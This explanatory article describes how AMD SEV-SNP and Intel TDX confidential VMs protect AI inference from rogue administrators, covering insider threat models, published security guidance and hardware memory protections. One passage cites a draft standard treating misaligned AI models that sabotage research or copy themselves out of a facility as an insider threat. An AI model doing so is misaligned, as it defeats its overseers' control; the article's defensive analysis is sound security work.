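# Protecting AI inference from a rogue administrator with AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX

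## What can a rogue administrator do to an AI inference service?

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) are server processor features that encrypt and isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The server's administrator should then be unable to read or alter what runs inside the virtual machine. AMD introduced the first version of its technology in 2016. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, reports that by early 2025 Microsoft Azure offered virtual machines with TDX, while Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services offered them with SEV-SNP.

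Cloud customers want this protection because they do not control the provider's staff. An organisation that runs an AI model in its own data centre or server room, and employs or directs the people who operate the machines, can use the same features against a rogue administrator. This is someone who abuses legitimate privileged access to the servers, or who has taken over the account of a person with that access.

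Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring protected virtual machines, identifies the model weights and the users' inputs as two things worth stealing from an inference server. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and the money spent on training went into producing them. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that a competitor could fine-tune or serve it at negligible extra cost. The inputs may contain personal or commercial secrets. Besides stealing data, an administrator might want to change the model's answers.

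The running example is an invented facility with 1,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, in 125 servers of eight GPUs each. All of them serve one model, whose weights take up 1 terabyte. At one byte per weight, the model has a trillion weights, which is within the range of hundreds of billions to a few trillion that *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives for the largest models. Each server holds a complete copy, spread over its GPUs at 125 gigabytes apiece. A thief needs only one of these 125 copies, and it would fit on a portable drive.

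### The layers of an ordinary server

The host is the physical server, including its firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the machine and prepares the hardware for use. The hypervisor creates and runs virtual machines, or guests, and gives each a share of the processor, memory and devices. Each guest has its own operating system, and the inference program runs on top of it.

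According to *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, a hypervisor platform keeps virtual machines apart and controls which devices each may use. Administrators also use it to prepare software images, start, pause and stop virtual machines, take snapshots, move a machine to another host and monitor its behaviour.

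An administrator usually does this work with root access, which on a Linux system bypasses the ordinary restrictions on files and programs. Someone with root inside a virtual machine controls only that machine, while someone with root on the host controls the software underneath all the virtual machines.

Conventional virtualisation protects the host and other guests from a compromised guest virtual machine, but it does not protect a guest from the host. Chandramouli's trust model treats everything inside a virtual machine as untrusted, including its operating system, and trusts the hardware, the core of the hypervisor and any host operating system beneath it.

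### One request, from disk to answer

The weights are stored as an encrypted file. When the service starts, the inference program fetches the file, obtains the decryption key from a key-management service (a separate system that holds keys and controls who may use them) and decrypts the weights in the server's main memory. It then copies them into the GPUs' memory over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and devices such as GPUs. Jain and colleagues explain that the weights stay there for as long as the service runs. The GPUs read them on every pass through the model without changing them.

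A user's prompt arrives over an encrypted connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two places where that encryption can end. The service can decrypt the prompt on arrival and forward it to the inference program, but then the machines that handle it on the way can read it. The encrypted channel can also extend to the protected environment where the model runs. In both cases, the inference program has the prompt as readable text, which it converts into numbers and passes to the GPUs. The GPUs combine those numbers with the model's weights, mostly by multiplying matrices, and produce the answer piece by piece. The program turns the result back into text, encrypts it and sends it to the user.

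*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry body the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines the three states that data passes through along this path. Data is at rest in storage, in transit while crossing a network and in use while a computer processes it. Disk encryption protects the weights at rest, and network encryption protects the prompt and answer in transit. Neither protects data in use, because the GPUs need the actual values of the weights and the prompt to multiply them.

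Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead in speed and data size at up to 10,000 times, with even simple image-recognition models taking minutes. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't guarantee that the server performed the right computation. A large language model's weights and prompts therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere inside the machine.

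On an ordinary server, the encryption keys are exposed along with the data. Software that reads an encrypted disk or holds an encrypted network connection normally keeps the key in memory while it does so. An administrator who can read that memory may obtain the key to the stored file and later open a copy of the file on another machine. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, even when storage and network traffic are encrypted. An owner's own administrator with root on the host can do the same.

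### What control of the host allows

On many Linux hosts, an administrator can write a virtual machine's memory to a file with one command, virsh dump. Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core* presents it as a troubleshooting tool for malfunctioning machines, but it also works on healthy ones. By default, the command pauses the guest while it writes the file and resumes it afterwards, according to IBM's *The virsh dump command*, but the administrator can change this with an option. The file could contain prompts, answers and keys. Around the time the service starts, it could also contain weights being loaded onto the GPUs.

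Once the weights have reached GPU memory, a dump of main memory may miss them, but GPU memory can also be attacked. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, TunnelS, that used driver-level access on a host to copy out GPU memory at high speed without interrupting inference.

Snapshots and live migration are ordinary maintenance functions. A snapshot serves a similar purpose to a dump. It saves a virtual machine's state, which may include memory as well as disk, so that the administrator can restore the machine later or examine the copy elsewhere. Live migration moves a running machine to another host, and an administrator could choose one that he or she has prepared.

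The administrator can also use a debugger to stop the running program at a chosen instruction, read the values in memory and change them before the program continues. On an unprotected inference server, the administrator could use this to read prompts as they arrive or alter an answer before it is sent.

A rogue administrator can replace the software image without access to a running machine. ANSSI notes that a malicious administrator can modify a workload before it starts. The altered inference program could behave normally towards users while writing each prompt to a hidden file or sending the decrypted weights to another server. Memory encryption alone does not prevent this attack, because the altered program would run inside the encrypted memory with the same access as the real one. The owner also needs a way to check what has started before handing over the decryption key.

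Files are an even easier target. An administrator who copies the encrypted weights can't use them immediately, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep the file until the key leaks or the encryption fails. Anyone who copies an unencrypted backup has the model, however well the inference servers protect their copy. Logs that record prompts expose users' data in the same way.

Finally, the administrator can switch off the machine or stop a single virtual machine. SEV-SNP and TDX do not prevent this. ANSSI treats it as a separate risk that buyers must keep in mind, and the Confidential Computing Consortium says current hardware protections do not cover attacks on availability.

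Most of these actions require no software flaw, and administrators do several of them for good reasons. In the example facility, an administrator who dumps the memory of one of the 125 servers could be starting a theft or trying to find out why the service keeps crashing.

### Removing the host from the circle of trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work as intended for a protection to hold. On an ordinary server, it includes the hardware, firmware, host operating system, hypervisor, guest operating system and inference program. The administrator controls several of these, so in practice the owner also has to trust the administrator.

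Confidential computing is meant to shorten that list. It runs the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is isolated by hardware and can prove what code it is running. The Consortium's definition of a TEE requires some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Its examples of unauthorised parties include the host operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators and the infrastructure's owner. The definition of confidential computing expressly covers an organisation's on-premises servers.

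Hardware has to enforce the boundary because a person who controls a lower layer of the machine can generally get around protections in the layers above. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel module, code loaded into the core of the operating system, that isolates one program from the rest. Another kernel module could disable it, and an administrator with root on the host can load one that does.

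A confidential VM is a TEE that contains an entire virtual machine and uses hardware to protect its memory and processor state from the host. This suits AI software well because the operating system, the deep-learning framework and the program that runs the model can all run inside it without major changes, as *RealmEye* notes. Chrapek and colleagues find TDX considerably easier to use than Intel SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs, but with TDX the user has to trust the whole guest operating system and its services.

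The owner must trust the software inside the confidential VM as well as the hardware manufacturer, which Bertani and colleagues describe as the only remaining point of trust. ANSSI counts that software as part of the TCB and warns that the hardware will not protect against a weak password or a vulnerable application there. If the example owner's administrators can log in to the guest as root, they can read the weights from inside, so shutting out the host achieves little. The host's security tools cannot see inside the VM to catch them. *RealmEye*, which deals with Arm's equivalent technology, describes how an intruder inside a protected machine could copy out weights, tamper with results and hide the activity without being detected by conventional monitoring from the hypervisor.

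In attestation, a remote party checks a report that identifies the software the confidential VM loaded and the firmware version the processor is running. A key held in the hardware signs the report.

### Four kinds of attacker

How much any of this is worth depends on whom the owner wants to keep out. ANSSI distinguishes four attackers:

- Another tenant rents or runs a virtual machine on the same host. Such a person should reach only his or her own resources, but a flaw in the isolation may reveal other people's data or even give control of the host.
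- A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee or partner, controls how workloads start and run, and can read or write their memory.
- A physical attacker can touch the server, read and write its memory directly and tap the connections between its components. The most capable may extract secrets from the TEE itself.
- The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, may obtain a copy of the private keys inside the processor. ANSSI includes here anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier.

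The rogue administrator is the attacker ANSSI calls the malicious administrator. Other tenants hardly matter in the example facility, where one owner runs one model on every server. The owner still has to trust the manufacturer, because every attestation report depends on the manufacturer's keys. According to ANSSI, processor vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections are meant to withstand, but the owner can't easily ignore them, because an administrator with root on all 125 servers may also have a badge that opens the server room.

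ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection against a malicious administrator in commercial products, but judges it too weak to stop one who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises users who face such a threat to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust, and to use confidential computing as an extra layer on dedicated hardware. The owner in the example already follows the first part of this advice by running the service in-house, but this replaces the cloud provider's administrators with the owner's own.

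## Why would an owner need protection from its own staff?

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who do not trust the provider's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to a typical inference service: the model owner, the user whose data goes into the model, and the service provider that runs the machines. In the example facility, the model owner is also the service provider.

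One objection is that the owner has no provider to distrust. It hires the administrators, decides what they may do, and can dismiss or sue them. According to ANSSI, commercial providers often present confidential computing as a way to give remote workloads the same protection as a local setup, but current products generally fall short. The owner in the example already has the local setup, so on this view, adding confidential VMs in-house means paying for a weaker version of the protection it already has.

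An employee, a contractor, or anyone who takes over either one's account can steal a company's model. The objection that a company can't steal its own model works only if the company acts like a single person.

### How many people does the owner have to trust?

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts on how someone might steal the weights of an advanced AI model, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The methods RAND lists include bribing employees, extorting them and placing a candidate in a job at the company. An outsider can also trick an employee into giving up a password, or break into their computer. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

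*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the RAND report's authors. Nevo imagines a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98% sure of each when the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

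The 2% is an assumption for a thought experiment, not a measured rate of theft. The calculation also treats the 50 people as independent, although a good screening process or a bad manager would affect many of them at once. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. Still, a company can trust each member of staff and have good reason to worry that at least one of them will leak something.

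Colleagues do not reliably spot an employee who steals data. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or changes in behaviour, before the arrest. In the other cases there was apparently no such warning, or nobody recorded one.

### Three documented leaks

The best-documented case of insider theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US indictment of March 2024, he took more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the servers that contain them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. His job gave him access to this material. He pasted it into a note-taking program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal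 cloud account.

Google noticed only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. It later learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

A confidential VM would have made no difference, because Ding copied documents that he was allowed to read on his own laptop and never needed to access a server's memory.

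The other two cases involve model weights. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, that irreversibly gave the public access to one of the most capable models of its time, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. *The Verge* reported that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan about a week later. The recipients had the weights as ordinary files, so whoever leaked them did not have to get past any protection. Meta could have kept the weights inside confidential VMs and only let researchers send prompts, but that would have been of little use to researchers who wanted to study the weights themselves.

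The French developer Mistral lost control of a model in January 2024. Users noticed that an anonymously uploaded model answered much like Mistral's own. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

A confidential VM might well have helped here. Mistral could have supplied encrypted weights and released the key only to an approved program in a confidential VM on the customer's server. The customer's employee could then have copied the encrypted file but not used it. However, Mensch did not describe the employee's job, and someone who could log in to the VM might still have reached the weights.

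All three leaks came from people with legitimate access, although only Ding worked for the company that lost the material. As far as the public record shows, none of these people dumped a server's memory. The cases are good evidence that insiders leak valuable AI material, but we can infer little from them about how often host administrators leak it.

### Who can reach what?

Five staff roles matter in the example facility. On an ordinary server, each provides a different way to reach the model or its users' data, so deciding what to protect requires considering each role separately.

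| Role | Normal job | Reach on an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Maintains the firmware, operating system and hypervisor | Virtual machines' memory, stored files, software images and, through the driver, GPU memory |
| Hardware technician | Installs and repairs servers, drives and cables | Drives, memory modules, ports and internal connections, without needing a login |
| Image signer | Approves the software image that the inference servers run | Weights and prompts on every server that starts a malicious image |
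| Key-release administrator | Runs the key-management service and sets its rules | The key to the stored weights; with a copy of the encrypted file, the whole model |
| Serving engineer | Deploys, updates and debugs the inference program | Prompts, answers, logs and, through the running program, the weights |

On an ordinary server, the host administrator can cross most of these boundaries. They can bypass the image signer's approval by replacing the software image, and the key-management service's rules by finding the key in memory.

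The host administrator's power also extends below the operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes the baseboard management controller, a separate small processor on the server's motherboard that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. It can install firmware and control how the server starts, and it works independently of the host's operating system. An owner that gives technicians accounts on these controllers also gives them some of the host administrator's power.

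Protection from a rogue host administrator is the best reason for using confidential VMs in-house. If the hardware keeps the host administrator out of the virtual machine, the owner's rules about images and keys begin to constrain that person too. Without that barrier, splitting the work among five roles does little to stop a rogue host administrator.

Even with confidential VMs as a barrier to host administrators, the other four roles still add to the risk. Suppose that the facility has four people in each of the five roles, that all of them can reach the weights, and that Nevo's 2% applies to each person. The chance that at least one of the 20 leaks the model is about 33%. If confidential VMs completely exclude the four host administrators and nothing else changes, the chance falls only to about 28%. Confidential VMs help the owner much more if the owner also uses the move to them to limit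 what the other 16 people can do alone.

### NVIDIA's division of trust

NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs used for AI, and its *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a similar division for organisations that run someone else's model on their own machines. It lists what each party controls and what the others should trust it with. The platform operator runs the physical hosts, firmware, networking, storage and the software that launches confidential VMs. The other parties trust it to keep the service available and launch the VMs correctly, but not with readable weights, model keys or the decrypted memory of a running VM.

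The model provider controls the weights, the contents of the software image and the conditions for releasing the key. A key-release authority checks the attestation evidence and applies those conditions. By default, it has no administrative access to the hosts or virtual machines. The enterprise that supplies the data decides who may use the service and what it may log, but never sees the weights. NVIDIA says these checks and key controls replace direct trust in the platform.

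The design assumes that the model provider and the site's owner are different organisations, with separate managers and staff and a commercial reason to check each other. In the example facility, the provider, the platform operator and the key-release authority are teams in one company. They may report to the same executive and log in through the same account system. If one person can reset the passwords of both a host administrator and a key-release administrator, that person can act as both, and separating the roles gives no protection.

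The owner can still use NVIDIA's list as a template for its own departments, but it has to make them independent of each other, as separate companies would already be.

NVIDIA sells the hardware, so its list of what the design does not protect against is especially useful. The list includes a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs users' data, a compromised key-release administrator, physical attack, and side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. Of the five roles, the image signer, serving engineer, key-release administrator and hardware technician therefore still have possible ways in. The design is aimed at the fifth, the host administrator, but does not protect against that person's use of side channels.

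### What the guidance asks for

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. It first expects a company to withstand insiders at SL3, mainly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and limiting what those people can do with them.

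RAND includes confidential computing only at SL4, where the attackers include leading state-sponsored groups, so it does not treat it as a requirement for stopping a disgruntled employee. The Ding case is consistent with this, because tighter control over what left his laptop would have been far more useful. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it not ready for production use in mid-2024.

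RAND also sets three conditions for the TEE at SL4:

- It must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not offer this at the time.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and remain there.
- The TEE must run only signed code that the company has specified and audited in advance. That code may output the model's response but not the weights, the key or anything else.

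These conditions deal with much of what NVIDIA leaves out. Physical protection is meant to stop people such as the hardware technician. If the key never leaves the TEE, no key-release administrator can hand it to a friend. The restrictions on code should stop a serving engineer from opening a command line inside the virtual machine and copying the weights. The audit gives someone a chance to catch a malicious image before the signer approves it.

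RAND's condition on keys is stricter than the arrangement NVIDIA describes, in which an outside service holds the model key and sends it to any workload that passes the checks. That arrangement suits 125 servers that all have to open the same encrypted file, but the owner must trust the key service's administrators. An owner that follows RAND literally needs another way to get the weights into each TEE.

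At SL5, RAND would go further and keep the weights in specialised devices modelled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that use keys without revealing them. These devices could run or fine-tune the model, but their hardware would prevent them from outputting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the owner of a model dangerous enough to need SL4 or above may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot access them directly. This comes close to directly answering the objection that an owner has nobody to fear in its own building.

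*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. It calls for AI processors that protect a model even if an attacker controls the host or physically attacks the hardware. Commercial products still fall short, partly because their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The draft also calls for five levels of staff background checks and monitoring, but leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

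Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the facility as "a distinct form of insider threat". Such a model might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an attacker might have compromised it. The draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although they expect many defences against states to help against it too. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees, contractors and administrators.

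How much a confidential VM helps here depends on where the AI is working. If an AI agent has a host administrator's account, the hardware should keep it out of the VM just as it would a person. The hardware hides the VM's contents from the host, but it does not stop software inside the VM, including a model running there, from sending data out.

Guo and Tomlinson say that confidential computing isolates data from data-centre operators, operating systems and hackers. They don't set conditions like RAND's or say which operators remain dangerous. Their draft covers the computing environment and leaves personnel and physical infrastructure to separate work, so an owner can't use it alone to plan for all five roles.

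### ANSSI's two-part verdict

ANSSI is more sceptical in its October 2025 position paper. It judges the technology too weak against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator, but also advises adding it to dedicated hardware. This can seem contradictory, since the administrator of dedicated hardware may be hostile too.

The negative half is based partly on the technology's record. Attackers and researchers have regularly got around these protections over the past ten years, for example by sending a confidential VM unexpected interrupts that change how its software behaves. Manufacturers do not claim to stop every side channel. None of the main products has passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, and ANSSI notes that the scheme has no profile for this kind of remote execution.

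ANSSI also complains that confidential VMs are hard to use properly. The owner has to check every piece of software from the VM's firmware upwards and harden the guest against a host that may feed it false information. Cloud customers cannot do the full check on current confidential VM services because the provider controls some of the early start-up code. This part of the criticism applies less to the example facility, since ANSSI says that customers can already deploy technical solutions on physical servers they control, though they need expert engineers to design them securely.

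Confidential VMs can help against a less determined or less capable attacker. ANSSI finds that they make it harder to read memory directly with administrator privileges, and that they are a good extra layer against malware that has gained those privileges. An administrator who runs an ordinary memory-dump command against a confidential VM should not get readable prompts or keys. Getting them would take a working attack on that processor and firmware version, and the skill to use it. Many people who might be tempted to run a single command could not carry out such an attack, although some rogue administrators could.

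Both halves are true because an extra obstacle can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can overcome it. ANSSI says that confidential computing is insufficient on its own to secure an entire system. Where active attacks from the host are a real concern, it tells users to verify all the software and firmware they rely on, release secrets only after that check succeeds, and install fixes for the latest known attacks. It also advises adopting the technology only when the expected benefit exceeds the development cost.

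## How do SEV-SNP and TDX keep the host out of a virtual machine?

SEV-SNP and TDX both encrypt a confidential VM's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. According to ANSSI, the processor decrypts data as it arrives from the memory chips, works on the readable values internally, and encrypts the results before sending them back to memory. The model can therefore run at close to normal speed, which homomorphic encryption does not allow.

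An administrator who can't read encrypted memory may still be able to corrupt it, put back an older copy or swap one piece for another. SEV-SNP and TDX therefore also control who can write to each part of the memory and where it appears inside the virtual machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020) describes how AMD added these protections in stages. The original SEV, from 2016, encrypted memory. In 2017, SEV-ES added encryption of the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, whenever control passed to the hypervisor. For both, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor. SEV-SNP is the first version for which AMD assumes a malicious hypervisor, so an owner worried about a rogue administrator needs SEV-SNP.

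### How a hypervisor maps memory

Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, so a server with 1 terabyte of memory has about 244 million pages. A virtual machine numbers its pages as if it had a computer to itself, and the hypervisor chooses which page of physical memory each number refers to. The hypervisor records these choices in page tables, which the processor reads when the virtual machine uses its memory.

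Suppose that a virtual machine stores a user's prompt in guest page 5, which the hypervisor has mapped to host page 900. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can change this mapping at any time, for example to free up memory. A rogue administrator could use the same power to map guest page 5 to host page 901 instead, and the software in the virtual machine would not notice.

In both designs, the virtual machine marks each of its pages as private or shared. The host can read and change shared pages, which the virtual machine needs to exchange data with disks, networks and other devices. AMD recommends protecting network traffic in shared pages with an encrypted protocol such as HTTPS. The protections described below apply only to private pages.

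### How SEV-SNP works

Chips with SEV-SNP contain the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor beside the main cores that runs AMD's firmware. It carries out the sensitive steps for a confidential VM, such as loading the VM's first software and signing its attestation reports. The hypervisor can request these steps but can't perform them itself.

To start a confidential VM, the hypervisor gives the security processor an initial software image. The security processor places the image in the VM's memory and computes a measurement of its contents and guest page numbers. The image starts out unencrypted, so AMD says it should contain no secrets. In the example facility, the owner would have to keep the weights and their key out of the image and supply them after attestation.

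Each VM has its own memory key, which comes from a hardware random number generator and is held in dedicated registers that software cannot read directly. If a hypervisor reads the VM's private memory, it gets the encrypted bytes.

#### The reverse map table

AMD's reverse map table works in the opposite direction from ordinary page tables, which map guest pages to host pages. It has one entry for each host page that virtual machines may use, and the entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular VM or the security processor. If a VM owns the page, the entry also records the guest page number it is mapped to. For example, if a VM's guest page 5 is stored in host page 900, the entry for host page 900 contains that VM's identifier and guest page number 5.

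The hypervisor can still edit its ordinary page tables. After the processor uses them to find a host page, it checks that page against the reverse map table. For a private page, the owner and the guest page number must both match. If either is wrong, the processor blocks the access and raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program.

The processor applies this check to every write, whoever makes it, but not to reads by the hypervisor. AMD relies on encryption to protect memory contents from those reads. The processor caches the results of recent checks to avoid repeating the full lookup.

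No software can write to the table directly. The hypervisor changes entries with the RMPUPDATE instruction, which assigns pages to VMs and takes them back. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) explain in *RMPocalypse* that the table's own entries protect the rest of it, but these entries don't exist until the table is set up, so the security processor does the setup.

#### Page validation

The reverse map table ensures that each host page belongs to only one guest page, but it does not prevent a hypervisor from assigning several host pages to the same guest page. For example, a hypervisor could assign host pages 900 and 901 to guest page 5, then switch between them.

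AMD closes this gap with page validation. Whenever the hypervisor assigns a page to a VM, the processor marks the new entry as not validated, and the VM cannot use the page as private memory until software inside the VM validates it with the PVALIDATE instruction. The hypervisor cannot run this instruction on the VM's behalf.

The VM's software must never validate the same guest page twice. It can either validate all its memory when it starts and accept no more, or keep a list of the pages it has validated. AMD's guarantee depends on this rule, so a bug in the guest operating system's page validation could let the hypervisor switch pages even if the hardware worked perfectly. *SEV-SNP Overview*, Singh's presentation for AMD, likewise describes the security as a combination of hardware and guest software.

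#### Privilege levels inside the VM

SEV-SNP can also divide a VM into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (the most powerful) to 3. The reverse map table then records whether each level may read, write to or run code from each private page. A small security program at level 0 could prevent the main operating system at level 3 from changing certain pages.

These levels are also useful against people other than the host administrator. A serving engineer with root in the main operating system at level 3 still can't override a restriction set at level 0. The owner could use this to protect the program that records logins, for example, but it probably wouldn't keep the weights from an engineer who controls the inference program.

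Level 0 can also filter the interrupts that reach the main operating system. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work to handle something else. ANSSI mentioned attacks that send unexpected interrupts when it criticized confidential VMs. AMD offers two modes that restrict the interrupts a hypervisor can send. The guest software has to support these modes, and the owner has to turn them on.

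#### Ciphertext hiding

The original SEV-SNP design lets the hypervisor repeatedly read a VM's encrypted data, or ciphertext, which can reveal information even without the key. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC server processors add an option called ciphertext hiding, which returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext when the hypervisor reads a private page. The host's software turns this option on, so an owner who relies on it should release the model key only if the option is on.

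### How TDX works

In TDX, a software module does much of the work that AMD's security processor does in SEV-SNP. Intel writes and signs this TDX module, which runs on the main processor cores between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. The *Intel TDX Module Base Spec* (Intel, September 2025) describes it.

The TDX module runs in a processor mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM) and occupies a reserved range of memory. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the processor aborts attempts by other software or devices to access that range. The hypervisor loads the module when the server starts but can't read or change it afterward.

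The hypervisor still decides when a confidential VM runs and how much memory it gets, but it has to call the TDX module to carry out each decision. When an interrupt stops a VM, the module saves the VM's register values in protected memory and replaces them with artificial ones before returning control to the hypervisor, so a debugger on the host would find only the artificial values.

#### Keys that only the module can use

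The memory controllers contain encryption engines, each with a table of numbered keys. The hypervisor assigns a key number to each confidential VM but has no access to the key itself.

The key number is in the upper bits of each memory address, and the encryption engine uses it to select the key. A hypervisor can't read a VM's memory by putting that VM's key number into an address of its own. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) explains that outside SEAM, the processor treats the address bits for private key numbers as reserved, so ordinary software can't use them.

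#### The secure page tables

TDX uses two sets of page tables for each confidential VM. The hypervisor controls the set for shared pages. Only the TDX module can edit the set for private pages, called the secure page tables. The module encrypts these tables with the VM's own key.

AMD's SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor edit its page tables and checks the result afterwards, while Intel's TDX requires the hypervisor to request each change from the TDX module. When the hypervisor asks to map a guest page to a host page, the module checks its own records to confirm that the host page is free and the guest page is not already mapped. If either check fails, the module refuses the request.

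A page added after the VM has started remains pending until software in the VM accepts it. The TDX module then fills the page with zeros before the VM can use it. As with AMD's page validation, the VM's software must keep track of which pages it has accepted and never accept the same guest page twice. Otherwise, a hypervisor could remove a page of data and replace it with zeros.

TDX has a rough equivalent of AMD's privilege levels. A confidential VM can contain up to three smaller virtual machines, and a primary one controls what they can do.

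#### Logical and cryptographic integrity

Intel offers two ways to detect unauthorised changes to private memory. One of them, logical integrity, uses an ownership bit for each cache line, the 64-byte block in which data moves between memory and the processor. On some platforms, the memory controller stores this bit. A write with a confidential VM's key sets the bit to 1, and any other write sets it to 0. If the VM later reads a line whose bit is 0, the hardware reports an error instead of returning the data.

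Other platforms keep one ownership bit for each 4-kilobyte page in a separate table. Only the TDX module can change these bits, and the memory controller checks them on writes by the host as well as on reads.

Cryptographic integrity keeps the ownership bit for each cache line and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that depends on a secret key. The memory controller computes the MAC from the encrypted data, the address and the ownership bit, and recomputes it on each read. Intel's module specification gives the MAC's length as 28 bits, so a random change has a 1 in 2^28 (about 1 in 268 million) chance of passing the check. A failed check ends the VM, so software can't keep trying.

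The MAC can catch changes that leave the ownership bit alone. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, software reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row, which changes the data but may leave the ownership bit at 1. However, the MACs take up space that the server would otherwise use to correct random memory errors. Intel acknowledges that this makes the memory less reliable, which an owner with 125 servers in continuous use would have to consider.

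### Three attempts by a host administrator

Suppose a host administrator in the example facility wants to attack the confidential VM that has a prompt in guest page 5. That page is stored in host page 900, and the VM's software has validated or accepted it.

#### Reading the page

The administrator first tries to copy host page 900 to a file. With SEV-SNP, the processor allows the read, but the file contains only ciphertext. If ciphertext hiding is on, the file contains a fixed value instead.

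With TDX, the memory controller detects that the page belongs to a confidential VM and that the read did not use a private key. According to Intel's module specification, it then returns zeros, but the later paper on memory protection describes a fixed pattern that depends on the machine. The administrator normally sees no error message, but the resulting file contains nothing useful.

Intel makes an exception for confidential VMs started in debug mode, which the host can inspect and modify. The VM's attestation report includes this setting, so the owner can withhold the key from any VM that has it on.

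#### Overwriting the page

Next, the administrator tries to replace the prompt with different text. On the AMD server, the processor looks up host page 900 in the reverse map table, finds that the VM owns it and blocks the write. The administrator's program gets a page fault.

The administrator could instead use RMPUPDATE to take the page away from the VM and then write to it. The page would no longer pass the checks for guest page 5, so the next time the VM tried to read the prompt, it would get an exception instead of the false text.

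The result on an Intel server depends on the platform. If the ownership bits are stored in a separate table, the memory controller drops the write. The administrator sees no error, and the VM continues with the original prompt.

On the other Intel platforms, the write succeeds, destroying the original data and setting the ownership bit to 0. When the VM reads the prompt, the hardware detects the mismatch and raises an error. The TDX module then marks the VM as permanently failed and notifies the hypervisor that it can't be run again, so the administrator has crashed the inference service without changing any of its answers.

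#### Putting a different page in its place

Finally, the administrator prepares host page 901 and tries to put it behind guest page 5. On the AMD server, this takes two steps:

1. The administrator uses RMPUPDATE to assign host page 901 to the VM as guest page 5. The processor marks the new entry as not validated.
2. The administrator edits the hypervisor's page tables so that guest page 5 leads to host page 901.

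Both steps succeed, but when the VM tries to use guest page 5, the processor finds the unvalidated entry and raises an exception. The VM's software has already validated guest page 5, so the exception is evidence of an attack, and the software can shut the VM down.

The administrator could try a page the VM has already validated, such as the one behind guest page 6. This also fails, because the reverse map table records that the page belongs at guest page 6.

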